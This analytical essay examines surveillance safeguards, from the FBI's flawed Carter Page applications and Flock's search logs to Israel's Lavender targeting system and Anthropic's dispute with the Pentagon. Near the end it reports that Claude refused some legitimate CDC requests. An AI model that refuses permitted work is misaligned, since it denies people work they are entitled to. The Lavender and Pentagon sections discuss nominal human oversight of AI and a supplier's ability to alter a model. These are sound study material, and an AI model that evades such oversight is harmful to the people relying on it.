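A judge who reads every page of an application can also approve a bad request if the application is inaccurate. In 2016 and 2017 the FBI obtained four successive approvals to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's first presidential campaign, whom it suspected of working with Russia. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. FBI agents had given the department's lawyers wrong or incomplete information, which made the case for probable cause look stronger than it was.

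The applications relied partly on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, whose account raised serious doubts about those reports, but two later applications left this out. The department has since told the court that it lacked sufficient grounds for the last two applications. An FBI lawyer pleaded guilty to altering an email that officials used to prepare the final one. The inspector general found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to open the investigation.

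The judges had little chance of discovering any of this. The inspector general's team examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses, while a judge sees an application written by the government. FBI policy requires every fact in an application to be "scrupulously accurate", and agents must keep a file of documents supporting each one, but the judge does not normally see the file.

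The inspector general then checked 29 applications concerning other Americans. In *Justice Department Inspector General Finds Broader Pattern of Errors in FISA Applications*, Setzer (2020) reports problems with all of them. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four, and the other 25 contained errors or inadequately supported facts. Many of these errors were small. The Justice Department later told the court that only two errors were material and that neither invalidated the surveillance, though it was assessing its own applications.

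These audits suggest how to test for a rubber stamp. An auditor could sample approved requests and first read each one as the judge saw it. If a request is plainly weak, for example because it contains only a claim that the police have information about a crime, the judge has failed. If it looks sound, the auditor would then compare it with the agency's own file. The Page applications failed mainly at this second stage, whereas the notes from three Russian district courts describe judges who accepted requests with almost nothing in them. Braver judges would help in the Russian case, but the FBI would still have misled them.

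Both American audits required an official who could read secret files, question agents and publish the results. An approval rate does not show whether such an official exists.

### An oversight board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an American review body whose members can read classified files on surveillance. It has five seats and needs three members to conduct official business. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that this left only Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term.

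Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that their dismissals were illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended that ruling in July, then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

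The Supreme Court's decision came in June 2026, and Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* summarises it as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. The privacy board case was still undecided in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to protect the board. If the two members lose, the law will still provide for five members with six-year terms, but each will know that a critical report could get them fired.

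The board's staff have continued to publish, and in April 2026 they issued a report on Section 702, shortly before the law was due to expire. Under this law, agencies collect foreign targets' messages, including those exchanged with Americans, and the FBI can search them for an American's name. The staff found that the programme remained valuable and that recent reforms had improved compliance. They also warned that the FBI might miss threats if agents searched for Americans too rarely.

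Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, called it "a BethCLOB report", a play on the board's initials, PCLOB. A spokesperson for the board replied that it was following rules for staff reports that members had adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum. The conclusions may be correct, and the staff can still be critical. PCLOB's *Events and Press* page lists another staff report that faults the FBI for not ranking domestic terrorism threats rigorously enough. But the same page lists an opinion article by Williams urging Congress to renew Section 702, so the only remaining member was campaigning for a power that the board reviews. In 2023, three of the board's five members recommended requiring court approval for the FBI's searches for Americans, and Williams dissented.

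Senators let the surveillance authority lapse because of concerns about Bill Pulte, the acting director of national intelligence, according to ABC News' *Jay Clayton confirmation as DNI could pave way for extension* (2026). During the renewal negotiations, the campaign group Demand Progress accused the administration of missing a deadline to publish a court opinion on continuing violations of the law.

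The board had more success in Brussels. EU law lets companies transfer personal data freely to a foreign country if the European Commission finds that the country protects the data adequately. In 2023 the Commission made this finding for American companies that join the Data Privacy Framework. The American privacy organisation EPIC describes the board's independent role as a core part of the framework's legal basis, since the board oversees how the United States handles Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The US government also consults the board before appointing the judges who hear those complaints.

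This is unusually good evidence of legitimation, because an identifiable audience accepted an arrangement partly because of a review body. The Commission had other motives, including valuable trade, and the board was working properly at the time. But the acceptance outlasted the board's ability to act. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the scheme, based on the situation in 2023, before the dismissals. PCLOB reports that Williams met the EU's justice commissioner in July 2026 to discuss the board's "continuing role". There is no evidence that Trump removed the members with Europe in mind. Still, a government that inherits a trusted safeguard can weaken it and keep benefiting from that trust for years.

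### A reason for every number plate search

FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell by 90 per cent, from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024. Newsday reports that intelligence officials attributed much of the drop to tighter rules, including a requirement that agents justify each search in writing. The number rose to 7,413 in 2025, still far below the 2023 level.

Flock Safety, an American company, also requires a reason for each search of its number plate cameras, with much poorer results. The cameras photograph passing vehicles and record their plates and features such as colour and model. Thousands of police agencies use them, and many let other agencies search their data, so one officer can look for a car across the country. In *The Law Can’t Keep Up With Flock’s AI Surveillance*, Bondank-Harmon (2026) imagines a woman driving to a peaceful protest in Chicago when a camera reads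 the pro-immigration slogan on her bumper sticker and alerts the authorities.

Police generally don't need a judge's or a supervisor's approval for a search. The officer types in a reason, and the system logs it. Journalists and campaigners have obtained many of these logs through public records requests, and they contain far more than a Russian wiretapping terminal would have recorded.

In May 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that local and state police had searched number plate data more than 4,000 times for federal immigration authorities or with a possible immigration purpose. Officers had entered reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. Illinois restricts the use of its number plate data for immigration enforcement, but state officials found 262 such searches of data from the suburb of Mount Prospect between mid-January and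 April 2025.

That same May, an officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman and gave as the reason that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety. EFF later obtained documents showing that the sheriff's office had opened a "death investigation" concerning the fetus. The officer's reason was unusually frank, but it didn't mention that the woman herself might be under investigation.

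EFF also examined more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies logged between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Some officers were investigating threats against the protesters, but others wrote just "protest" and named no crime. The protest-related searches were fewer than one in 10,000 of the total, but EFF could count only those where the officer had mentioned a protest, so it would have missed anyone who looked up the same cars and typed "investigation".

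### What an auditor can do with the word "investigation"

If the audit standard is that every search must have a legitimate police purpose, an officer who writes "investigation" asserts that the search had one without giving any details, so the auditor can confirm only that the officer filled in the box.

A case number would help much more, because the auditor could open the file and check whether it concerned that car, that week and a real offence. It would also make lying riskier. The police chief of Sedgwick, a small town in Kansas, searched for his former girlfriend's car 164 times and her new boyfriend's 64 times, giving false reasons that were more specific than "investigation", such as a missing child and a drug investigation. Anyone who had asked to see the missing child's file would have caught him. Having to enter a reason did not stop him, but the log later helped to prove what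 he had done.

After the findings in Illinois, Flock said it would block searches of the state's cameras if the officer's reason mentioned a forbidden purpose such as immigration or abortion. This stops officers who don't know the rule and answer honestly, but an officer who writes "investigation" can still search, which gives other officers a reason to do the same. Later logs would then contain fewer forbidden words whether or not the police had changed what they were searching for.

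The FBI's rule probably worked better because someone reads what agents write. Since 2024 the Justice Department has had to audit every search that the FBI identifies as concerning an American, and it reports violations to the surveillance court. An agent who writes something meaningless can expect a lawyer to ask about it. Most police officers who search Flock's network have no such reviewer outside their own force.

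Flock defends its system by saying the log makes officers accountable. This is partly true, since nearly all the evidence against its customers comes from the logs. Flock has also lost business because of the logs. In August 2025 the city of Evanston, Illinois, moved to end its contract after a state audit found that Flock had given federal border officials access to Illinois data. It is less clear how many cities bought the cameras because they trusted the log.

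### Lavender's list of 37,000 people

A reviewer with a list of names and very little time faces the same temptation as a police officer with an empty box to fill in. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023 and had been directly involved in using AI to find targets. Abraham shared their accounts with the Guardian before publication, and it reported them at the same time.

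According to these officers, the army trained Lavender on information about known fighters. The system then looked for similar features among Gaza's other residents, such as being in a messaging group with a known fighter or changing phones often, and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Commanders set the score at which someone became a target, and the list of targets grew when they lowered it. At one point the list contained about 37,000 people.

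The 10 per cent error rate comes from an internal check. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that it was right about their links to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the information behind each name. The check, a kind of audit, thus appears to have reduced later scrutiny of individual cases. If the same error rate applied to the whole list, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. That figure is not a count of deaths, since the army did not attack everyone on the list. It is also unclear how the staff decided who really belonged to Hamas.

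The figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer. He said he reviewed dozens of targets a day and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women fighters. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

This check would catch one type of mistake, but it would not help a man who shared a fighter's name or used a phone that had once belonged to one. The officers mentioned both errors. The approval rate would also be misleading here. If five names in a hundred belonged to women, a reviewer who approved every man the system marked would still refuse 5 per cent of the names, and might appear more careful than the American surveillance court.

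Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This rule resembles the proportionality test but permits far more harm. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter. If so, the fixed allowance replaced much of the judgement that the law requires in each case.

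### What the Israeli military says

The Israeli military rejected this account and said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied it was a list of people soldiers could attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition, and require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm for each strike.

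Both accounts could be partly true. The military described its rules, while the six officers described what they said they had seen, and officers under pressure could complete a required independent examination in 20 seconds. The officers had first-hand knowledge and their accounts agree on the main points, but outsiders cannot question them, and six people may not be typical of everyone who reviewed targets.

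The claim that the military had no such system is harder to accept. The Guardian found a video of a February 2023 talk in which the head of data science in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, explained how it had used machine learning to find Hamas members during fighting in 2021. He also said that people made the decisions. The talk supports the officers' account of what the software did, but doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed its results two years later.

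Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how often they rejected one for a reason other than the person's sex, would settle much of the dispute. Those records are secret, and a person killed in an air strike cannot ask a court to examine them. The military's assurances did not convince everyone abroad. Two days after the report appeared, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he was deeply troubled by accounts of AI helping to select targets.

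### Promises to keep humans in control

Governments have responded to such fears by promising that people will stay in control of military AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in its written account of their meeting.

In November 2026 Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to a Voice of America report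 that month.

Even in writing, Bessent's promise would allow very brief reviews. By the Israeli officers' account, a human was involved in the decision about every name on Lavender's list, so the army could have kept the promise while spending 20 seconds on each name. China's wording covers all AI, but a commander who sets a system's threshold and can switch it off could also say that it was under human control.

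Each country's earlier policy has a similar gap. The US Defense Department requires weapons that select targets to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not say how much is appropriate. That policy concerns weapons, so it may not cover software that only recommends names to an analyst. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that, among other things, operate without any human intervention and cannot be stopped once started. A system that requires a person to click once before it acts would not fit that description.

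To be auditable, a pledge would have to specify what the reviewer must see before approving a target, such as the evidence behind the score, and require a log of the time spent, the decision and the reason. Someone outside the chain of command would also need to compare a sample of approvals with the underlying intelligence, as the American inspector general did with the surveillance applications. Armies have good reasons to keep such files from the public and from each other, but not from an outsider with a security clearance. Neither government's account of the Shenzhen talks mentioned such an arrangement.

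## What separates working safeguards from empty ones

Outside access to an agency's files matters as much for surveillance as for weapons, but was rarely enough by itself. The table compares thirteen arrangements as they stood during the main events of each case. Its last column names an audience only where there is some sign that the safeguard helped persuade that audience or clearly failed to.

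| Safeguard | Who appoints the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Can the reviewer stop it? | What outsiders can read | Who can sue or complain | Whom it persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian wiretap warrants | President | The request, often without evidence | On paper, but agencies can listen without asking | Approval totals | People who can prove a tap | A St Petersburg court, but not Strasbourg |
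| Court review of Moscow face searches | President | Two pictures to compare | Only the fine | Detention totals | The person fined | Moscow City Court |
| British bulk interception, old law | Prime minister | Warrants and analysts' reasons | Yes, through a tribunal | Totals and legal rulings | Anyone who suspects it | Strasbourg, in part |
| Swedish bulk interception | Government | Missions and agency files | Yes | Inspection reports, but no court decisions | Anyone, but replies give no reasons | Strasbourg, in part |
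| Bulgarian National Bureau | Parliament | Some files | Weak powers | Yearly totals | People it tells of unlawful surveillance | No clear audience |
| Hungarian ministerial approval | Prime minister | A request, without required evidence | Yes | Findings of the Pegasus inquiry | Few, since targets get no notice | Not the European Parliament |
| Chinese rules on police cameras | Police superiors | Police records | Yes, internally | Signs near cameras | People who learn of a search | No clear audience |
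| Belgrade impact assessment | Parliament | The assessment, plus inspections | Unclear | The commissioner's opinion | The person affected | Not the commissioner |
| Ugandan data regulator | A government agency | No known review of the cameras | Unlikely | Very little | Any organisation | No clear audience |
| US surveillance court | Chief justice | The application, but not the FBI's file | Yes | Totals and some rulings | Few, since most targets never learn of it | No clear audience |
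| US privacy oversight board | President and Senate | Classified files | No | Reports | Nobody, through the board | European Commission |
| Flock's search log | Each police force | A typed reason | Rarely | Logs, on request | Depends on the state | Unclear |
| Reviews of Lavender's targets | The army | Mainly the target's sex, officers said | Yes | Nothing | Nobody, in practice | Not the UN Secretary-General |

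### What goes with a real refusal

Whether reviewers keep their jobs after an unwelcome decision seems to matter more than who appoints them. The American oversight board had access to classified files, but it could do little after the president fired three of its members. Who appoints a reviewer does not help much in predicting refusals. The British prime minister appointed the interception commissioner, and a parliament controlled by President Vučić's party elected the Serbian commissioner who rejected the Belgrade assessment.

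A formal power to refuse is an even worse guide to whether a safeguard works. Russian judges, Hungary's justice minister and the Israeli officers who reviewed Lavender's targets all had that power, but they were not effective safeguards. The Serbian commissioner may not have had the power to switch off any cameras, yet his published opinion probably helped to hold back face recognition in Belgrade.

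Reviewers found serious faults when they could compare an agency's account with other evidence. British inspectors interviewed analysts, and the American inspector general opened the FBI's own files. The American surveillance court saw only the government's applications. It could refuse a whole category of intelligence on legal grounds, but it could not spot the errors in the applications about Carter Page.

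A government must also face consequences for ignoring a refusal. Campaigners could use the Serbian commissioner's opinion against the ministry, and officials in Evanston, who moved to drop Flock, answer to local voters. The Strasbourg court criticised Russia's wiretaps in far more detail, but no institution inside Russia acted on the criticism. Decisions must come in time, too. Hungary's supreme court overturned the first ban on the 2025 Pride march too late to help.

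Many refusals concerned things the government could easily do without, such as a facial-recognition gate at a Hangzhou wildlife park or recordings from an unapproved wiretap in a Russian criminal trial. Thirteen cases are also too few to establish a rule, especially when good evidence exists mainly where it came out through courts, leaks or records laws. And a government willing to accept refusals may also be more willing to open its files, in which case access is more a sign of restraint than a cause of it.

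### Six systems and ten stages

Sania and colleagues asked which features of an AI system support authoritarian practices. They expected the answer to vary significantly between liberal democracies, authoritarian states and hybrid regimes. To test this, they chose six systems that use AI for surveillance or prediction, operate under different governments and have enough documentation in English. Their sources included procurement notices, technical audits, leaked screenshots and testimony to tribunals, and they read most of them in July and August 2025.

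They traced each system through ten stages: the original idea, its public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, built-in safeguards and current state. At the testing stage, for instance, they asked who evaluated the system and how well it performed. They then recorded the features that contributed to any of six characteristics of authoritarian rule.

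Two of these characteristics are the erosion of accountability and symbolic safeguards. Coercive capacity is the executive's control of force and threats. Information control includes invasive monitoring. Anticipatory repression is coercing people before they act. Boundary control is drawing categories that exclude a group from political life or deny its members' rights.

| System | Place and use | Characteristics found | State at the time of the study |
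|---|---|---|---|
| Flock's number plate cameras | United States, policing | Coercive capacity, eroded accountability, symbolic safeguards | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | Britain, policing | Coercive capacity, eroded accountability | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, welfare fraud | Boundary control | Dismantled |
| Lavender | Gaza, Israeli military targeting | Coercive capacity, eroded accountability, symbolic safeguards, boundary control | Reportedly out of use, unconfirmed |
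| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, policing | Coercive capacity, information control, anticipatory repression, boundary control | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow metro, payments and policing | Coercive capacity, eroded accountability, information control, anticipatory repression | Expanding |

The researchers found no clean division between democratic and authoritarian regimes. British police, for example, used the vans without a dedicated law on facial recognition. Independent evaluators from the University of Essex noted that operators had wide freedom to decide when using the vans was proportionate, and procedures differed between deployments. A system can also be dangerous without sophisticated AI. In Xinjiang, people were selected for detention using fairly simple rules, although the cameras feeding the platform used advanced image recognition.

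Sania and colleagues also compared centralised and fragmented systems. Moscow and Xinjiang have centralised systems, in which few institutions can veto the leadership. Flock's network is fragmented. Businesses and homeowners' associations own the data their cameras collect, and they receive no legal or ethical training. Informal sharing with local police can give federal agencies a way around state restrictions. No single body is clearly responsible for misuse, which also makes the network hard to dismantle.

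### Does the type of government still matter?

There is good evidence for the study's more modest conclusion that regime type does not fully explain where enabling features appear. Privacy International likewise includes Britain, Brazil and the United States among its examples of authoritarian use. But researchers who look for harmful features in surveillance systems will probably find some in every country. Sania and colleagues left features that might reduce harm for future work, so they did not compare how often courts, journalists or elections stopped each system.

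The researchers' own results also differ by regime, with information control and anticipatory repression found only in the Chinese and Russian systems. If two of the six systems shared a characteristic by chance, those two would be the Chinese and Russian ones one time in fifteen. But the researchers did not choose the systems at random, and someone else might have classed American police searches for protesters' cars as information control.

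Symbolic safeguards appear only in the American and Israeli systems, which is surprising because the concept describes authoritarian government. The likely reason is that unenforced safeguards are easier to detect in those systems. To prove that officials do not enforce a safeguard, a researcher needs logs, as with Flock, or insiders who talk, as with Lavender. Sania and colleagues found less information about oversight in Moscow and Xinjiang, so they could easily have missed unenforced rules there, such as the Russian Constitutional Court's 1998 ruling.

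The table also records only whether a characteristic is present, not how severe it is. Flock's cameras and the Xinjiang platform both have "widespread data integration", but only the Xinjiang platform was used in a campaign of mass detention. None of the six systems comes from a clearly hybrid regime such as Serbia's. Carrozza and colleagues think such countries face the greatest risk, because ready-made surveillance packages let their governments quickly gain powers that China built up over decades.

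### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam's city government built SlimmeCheck to select welfare applications for closer review. It used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each factor adds to a score. In early tests, the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch or had a non-Western nationality.

MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported in June 2025 that the city had adjusted the training data to remove the bias and tried the model on real applications in 2023. The bias then reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned it.

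This refusal was easier because outside evaluators could examine the model, the city did not yet depend on it, and caseworkers could carry on as before. Dutch politicians also had a recent warning, since a scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud had brought down the national government in 2021. Sania and colleagues recommend that officials set performance limits before a pilot begins, partly because clear results let them withdraw a system without losing face.

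The six cases are too few to show whether democracy explains why Amsterdam's system was withdrawn. Officials formally dismantled only that one of the four democratic systems, and neither of the two authoritarian ones. American cities and British police were expanding theirs, and the British vans had also gone through independent evaluation.

SlimmeCheck also failed at its job, and a bias audit is well suited to detecting that kind of failure. But a system that accurately identified peaceful protesters of every nationality could pass the same audit. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that any such system needs a threshold for labelling someone risky. A low threshold flags innocent people and can provoke a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents. An accuracy audit that reduced both kinds of error would protect some innocent people, but it would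 also help a repressive government find its opponents.

### Banning a use outright

Groups such as EDRi and SHARE want governments to prohibit biometric surveillance of public spaces, whatever procedures surround it. Their argument is practical as well as moral, because it is much easier for an inspector to establish that police are running live facial recognition than to judge whether a warrant was proportionate, which requires secret evidence. A ban also works best early. Carrozza and colleagues warn that once a government has connected a facial recognition network to its identity databases, the network is difficult to remove, even after that government loses power. They call for a much clearer framework of permitted and forbidden uses.

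A government that can ignore a warrant requirement can also ignore or repeal a ban. Turkey prohibited untargeted interception, but a court there approved it anyway. Police in democracies have also found ways around bans. In 2019, San Francisco barred its city departments from using facial recognition, but the Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had since asked other agencies to run searches at least five times.

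Most legislators want exceptions to bans for cases such as child kidnappings, and someone has to decide whether each exception applies. The EU's ban on police use of live biometric identification has three exceptions, so it still relies on judges and impact assessments. The EU Act also excludes defence entirely (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). A ban is easier to check than a procedure, but it still needs an institution that will act on violations.

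### Conditions on exports and aid

In 2019 David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, called for a moratorium on sales of private surveillance tools until safeguards that complied with human rights were in place. But a buyer might meet such a condition just by passing a statute. Russia's wiretap law might well have satisfied an exporter who checked only the text.

A better condition would require proof that safeguards are applied in practice, such as a sample of refused requests, access to search logs, or evidence that officers had been fired for unlawful searches. The Leahy laws in the United States come closer to this by barring aid to a foreign security unit if there is credible information that it has committed gross human rights violations. Aid therefore depends on the unit's conduct, not its country's laws. The EU likewise tied money to a government's conduct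 when it froze funds for Hungary.

Buyers can avoid export conditions by going to another seller. China and the United States together made only 28 per cent of the sales that Beraja and colleagues counted, so a customer refused by either country would often have alternatives. Conditions should therefore work best for products with few substitutes, or when several exporting countries adopt them together. Governments that sell to allies also have reasons to accept weak proof of compliance.

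### The case for keeping hollow rules

Some lawyers and campaigners would rather have an unenforced rule than none, because they can quote it back at the government. Research on human rights treaties partly supports them. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui (2005) found that governments often ratified such treaties for show, and that some then behaved worse. But they also found that links to international civil society improved governments' behaviour. Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), found the clearest benefits in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, where people had reason to use the law and some chance of succeeding.

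The Soviet Union, for example, signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975, largely to gain recognition of Europe's postwar borders, and accepted its passage on human rights as well. The next year, dissidents in Moscow set up a group to document violations, and its reports gave Western governments evidence to raise at later conferences. The authorities imprisoned or exiled so many members that the group closed in 1982.

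That outcome is also the most serious objection to the argument. People who rely on a hollow rule identify themselves to the state, and they may be punished long before anything improves. Meanwhile, the rule may reassure a court or a foreign government. Whether a hollow rule is worth having despite these risks depends on how many people can use it safely, so the argument is stronger for Serbia than for Xinjiang.

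A rule is also more useful to critics when it makes officials disclose something specific. Serbian law required the interior ministry to produce a document, which campaigners could then examine and criticise. Flock's logs and the Russian courts' statistics also gave critics specific evidence. A principle such as "protect privacy" is much less useful to them because officials can affirm it without disclosing anything.

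### Limits inside the technology

Sania and colleagues concluded from the Flock and Lavender cases that rules which depend on users' cooperation are not enough, and that developers should build safeguards into the system. For example, software could block searches that lack a valid case number, or automatically delete recordings after a week. Safeguards like these are harder for an officer in a hurry to skip than a written instruction.

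However, software is poor at recognising purpose. Flock's word filter in Illinois, for example, was easy to evade. Built-in limits can also block legitimate work. In 2025, Anthropic's AI model Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

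More fundamentally, whoever controls the settings can change them. Russia's communications rules prohibited interception equipment from keeping a log, so engineers who built one in would have broken the law. Anastasopoulos and Lian observe that large platforms in China must update their algorithm filings when they change their systems, which lets the state monitor the settings as well as the results. Technical limits can restrain individual officers, but they offer little protection against a government that can order the manufacturer to remove them.

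### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier outside the government's control might hold such limits in place. Anthropic tried this with Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The terms thus protected foreigners less from surveillance, much as British interception law did.

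In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

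Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave some six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

The two restrictions were weak safeguards. They existed only in the contract, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce them through the technology. The company could not read the department's prompts, alter a model after delivery or switch it off. A monitor in the government version scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores. If officials had used Claude to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, the company would probably have learned of it from the press. There is no record of the restrictions stopping a particular operation.

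The department still objected strongly. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception, which would have made a private firm responsible for prior authorisation. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. This objection is serious in a democracy because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company with different values could use the same power to obstruct legitimate defence.

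The objection is weaker if the law itself is too permissive. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, stressed in a court filing that the department and other agencies already collect a great deal of data, and that applying AI tools to it could be very dangerous. In an authoritarian state, a promise to use a system only for lawful purposes would mean very little, because the government writes the law and chooses the judges.

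Anthropic's position also depended on the company staying firm. The Conversation's *From oversight to coercion* (2026) reports that the company dropped binding commitments from its main safety policy during the dispute, and that the American military was still using Claude to select targets in Iran a week after the ban. OpenAI weakened Anthropic's position further by making its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In an internal memo published by the news site The Information, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. By September, according to Constantin, a senior Pentagon official said 90 per cent of the department's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic.

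Two courts have ruled differently on the punishment. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the supply chain statute. She noted that the department kept negotiating after declaring the company a threat, and that Michael wrote on 4 March that "we are very close here". Under her ruling, the department could still choose another supplier.

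On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different statute. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence contracts.

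On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argues the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will not have to buy AI from a company that restricts its use.
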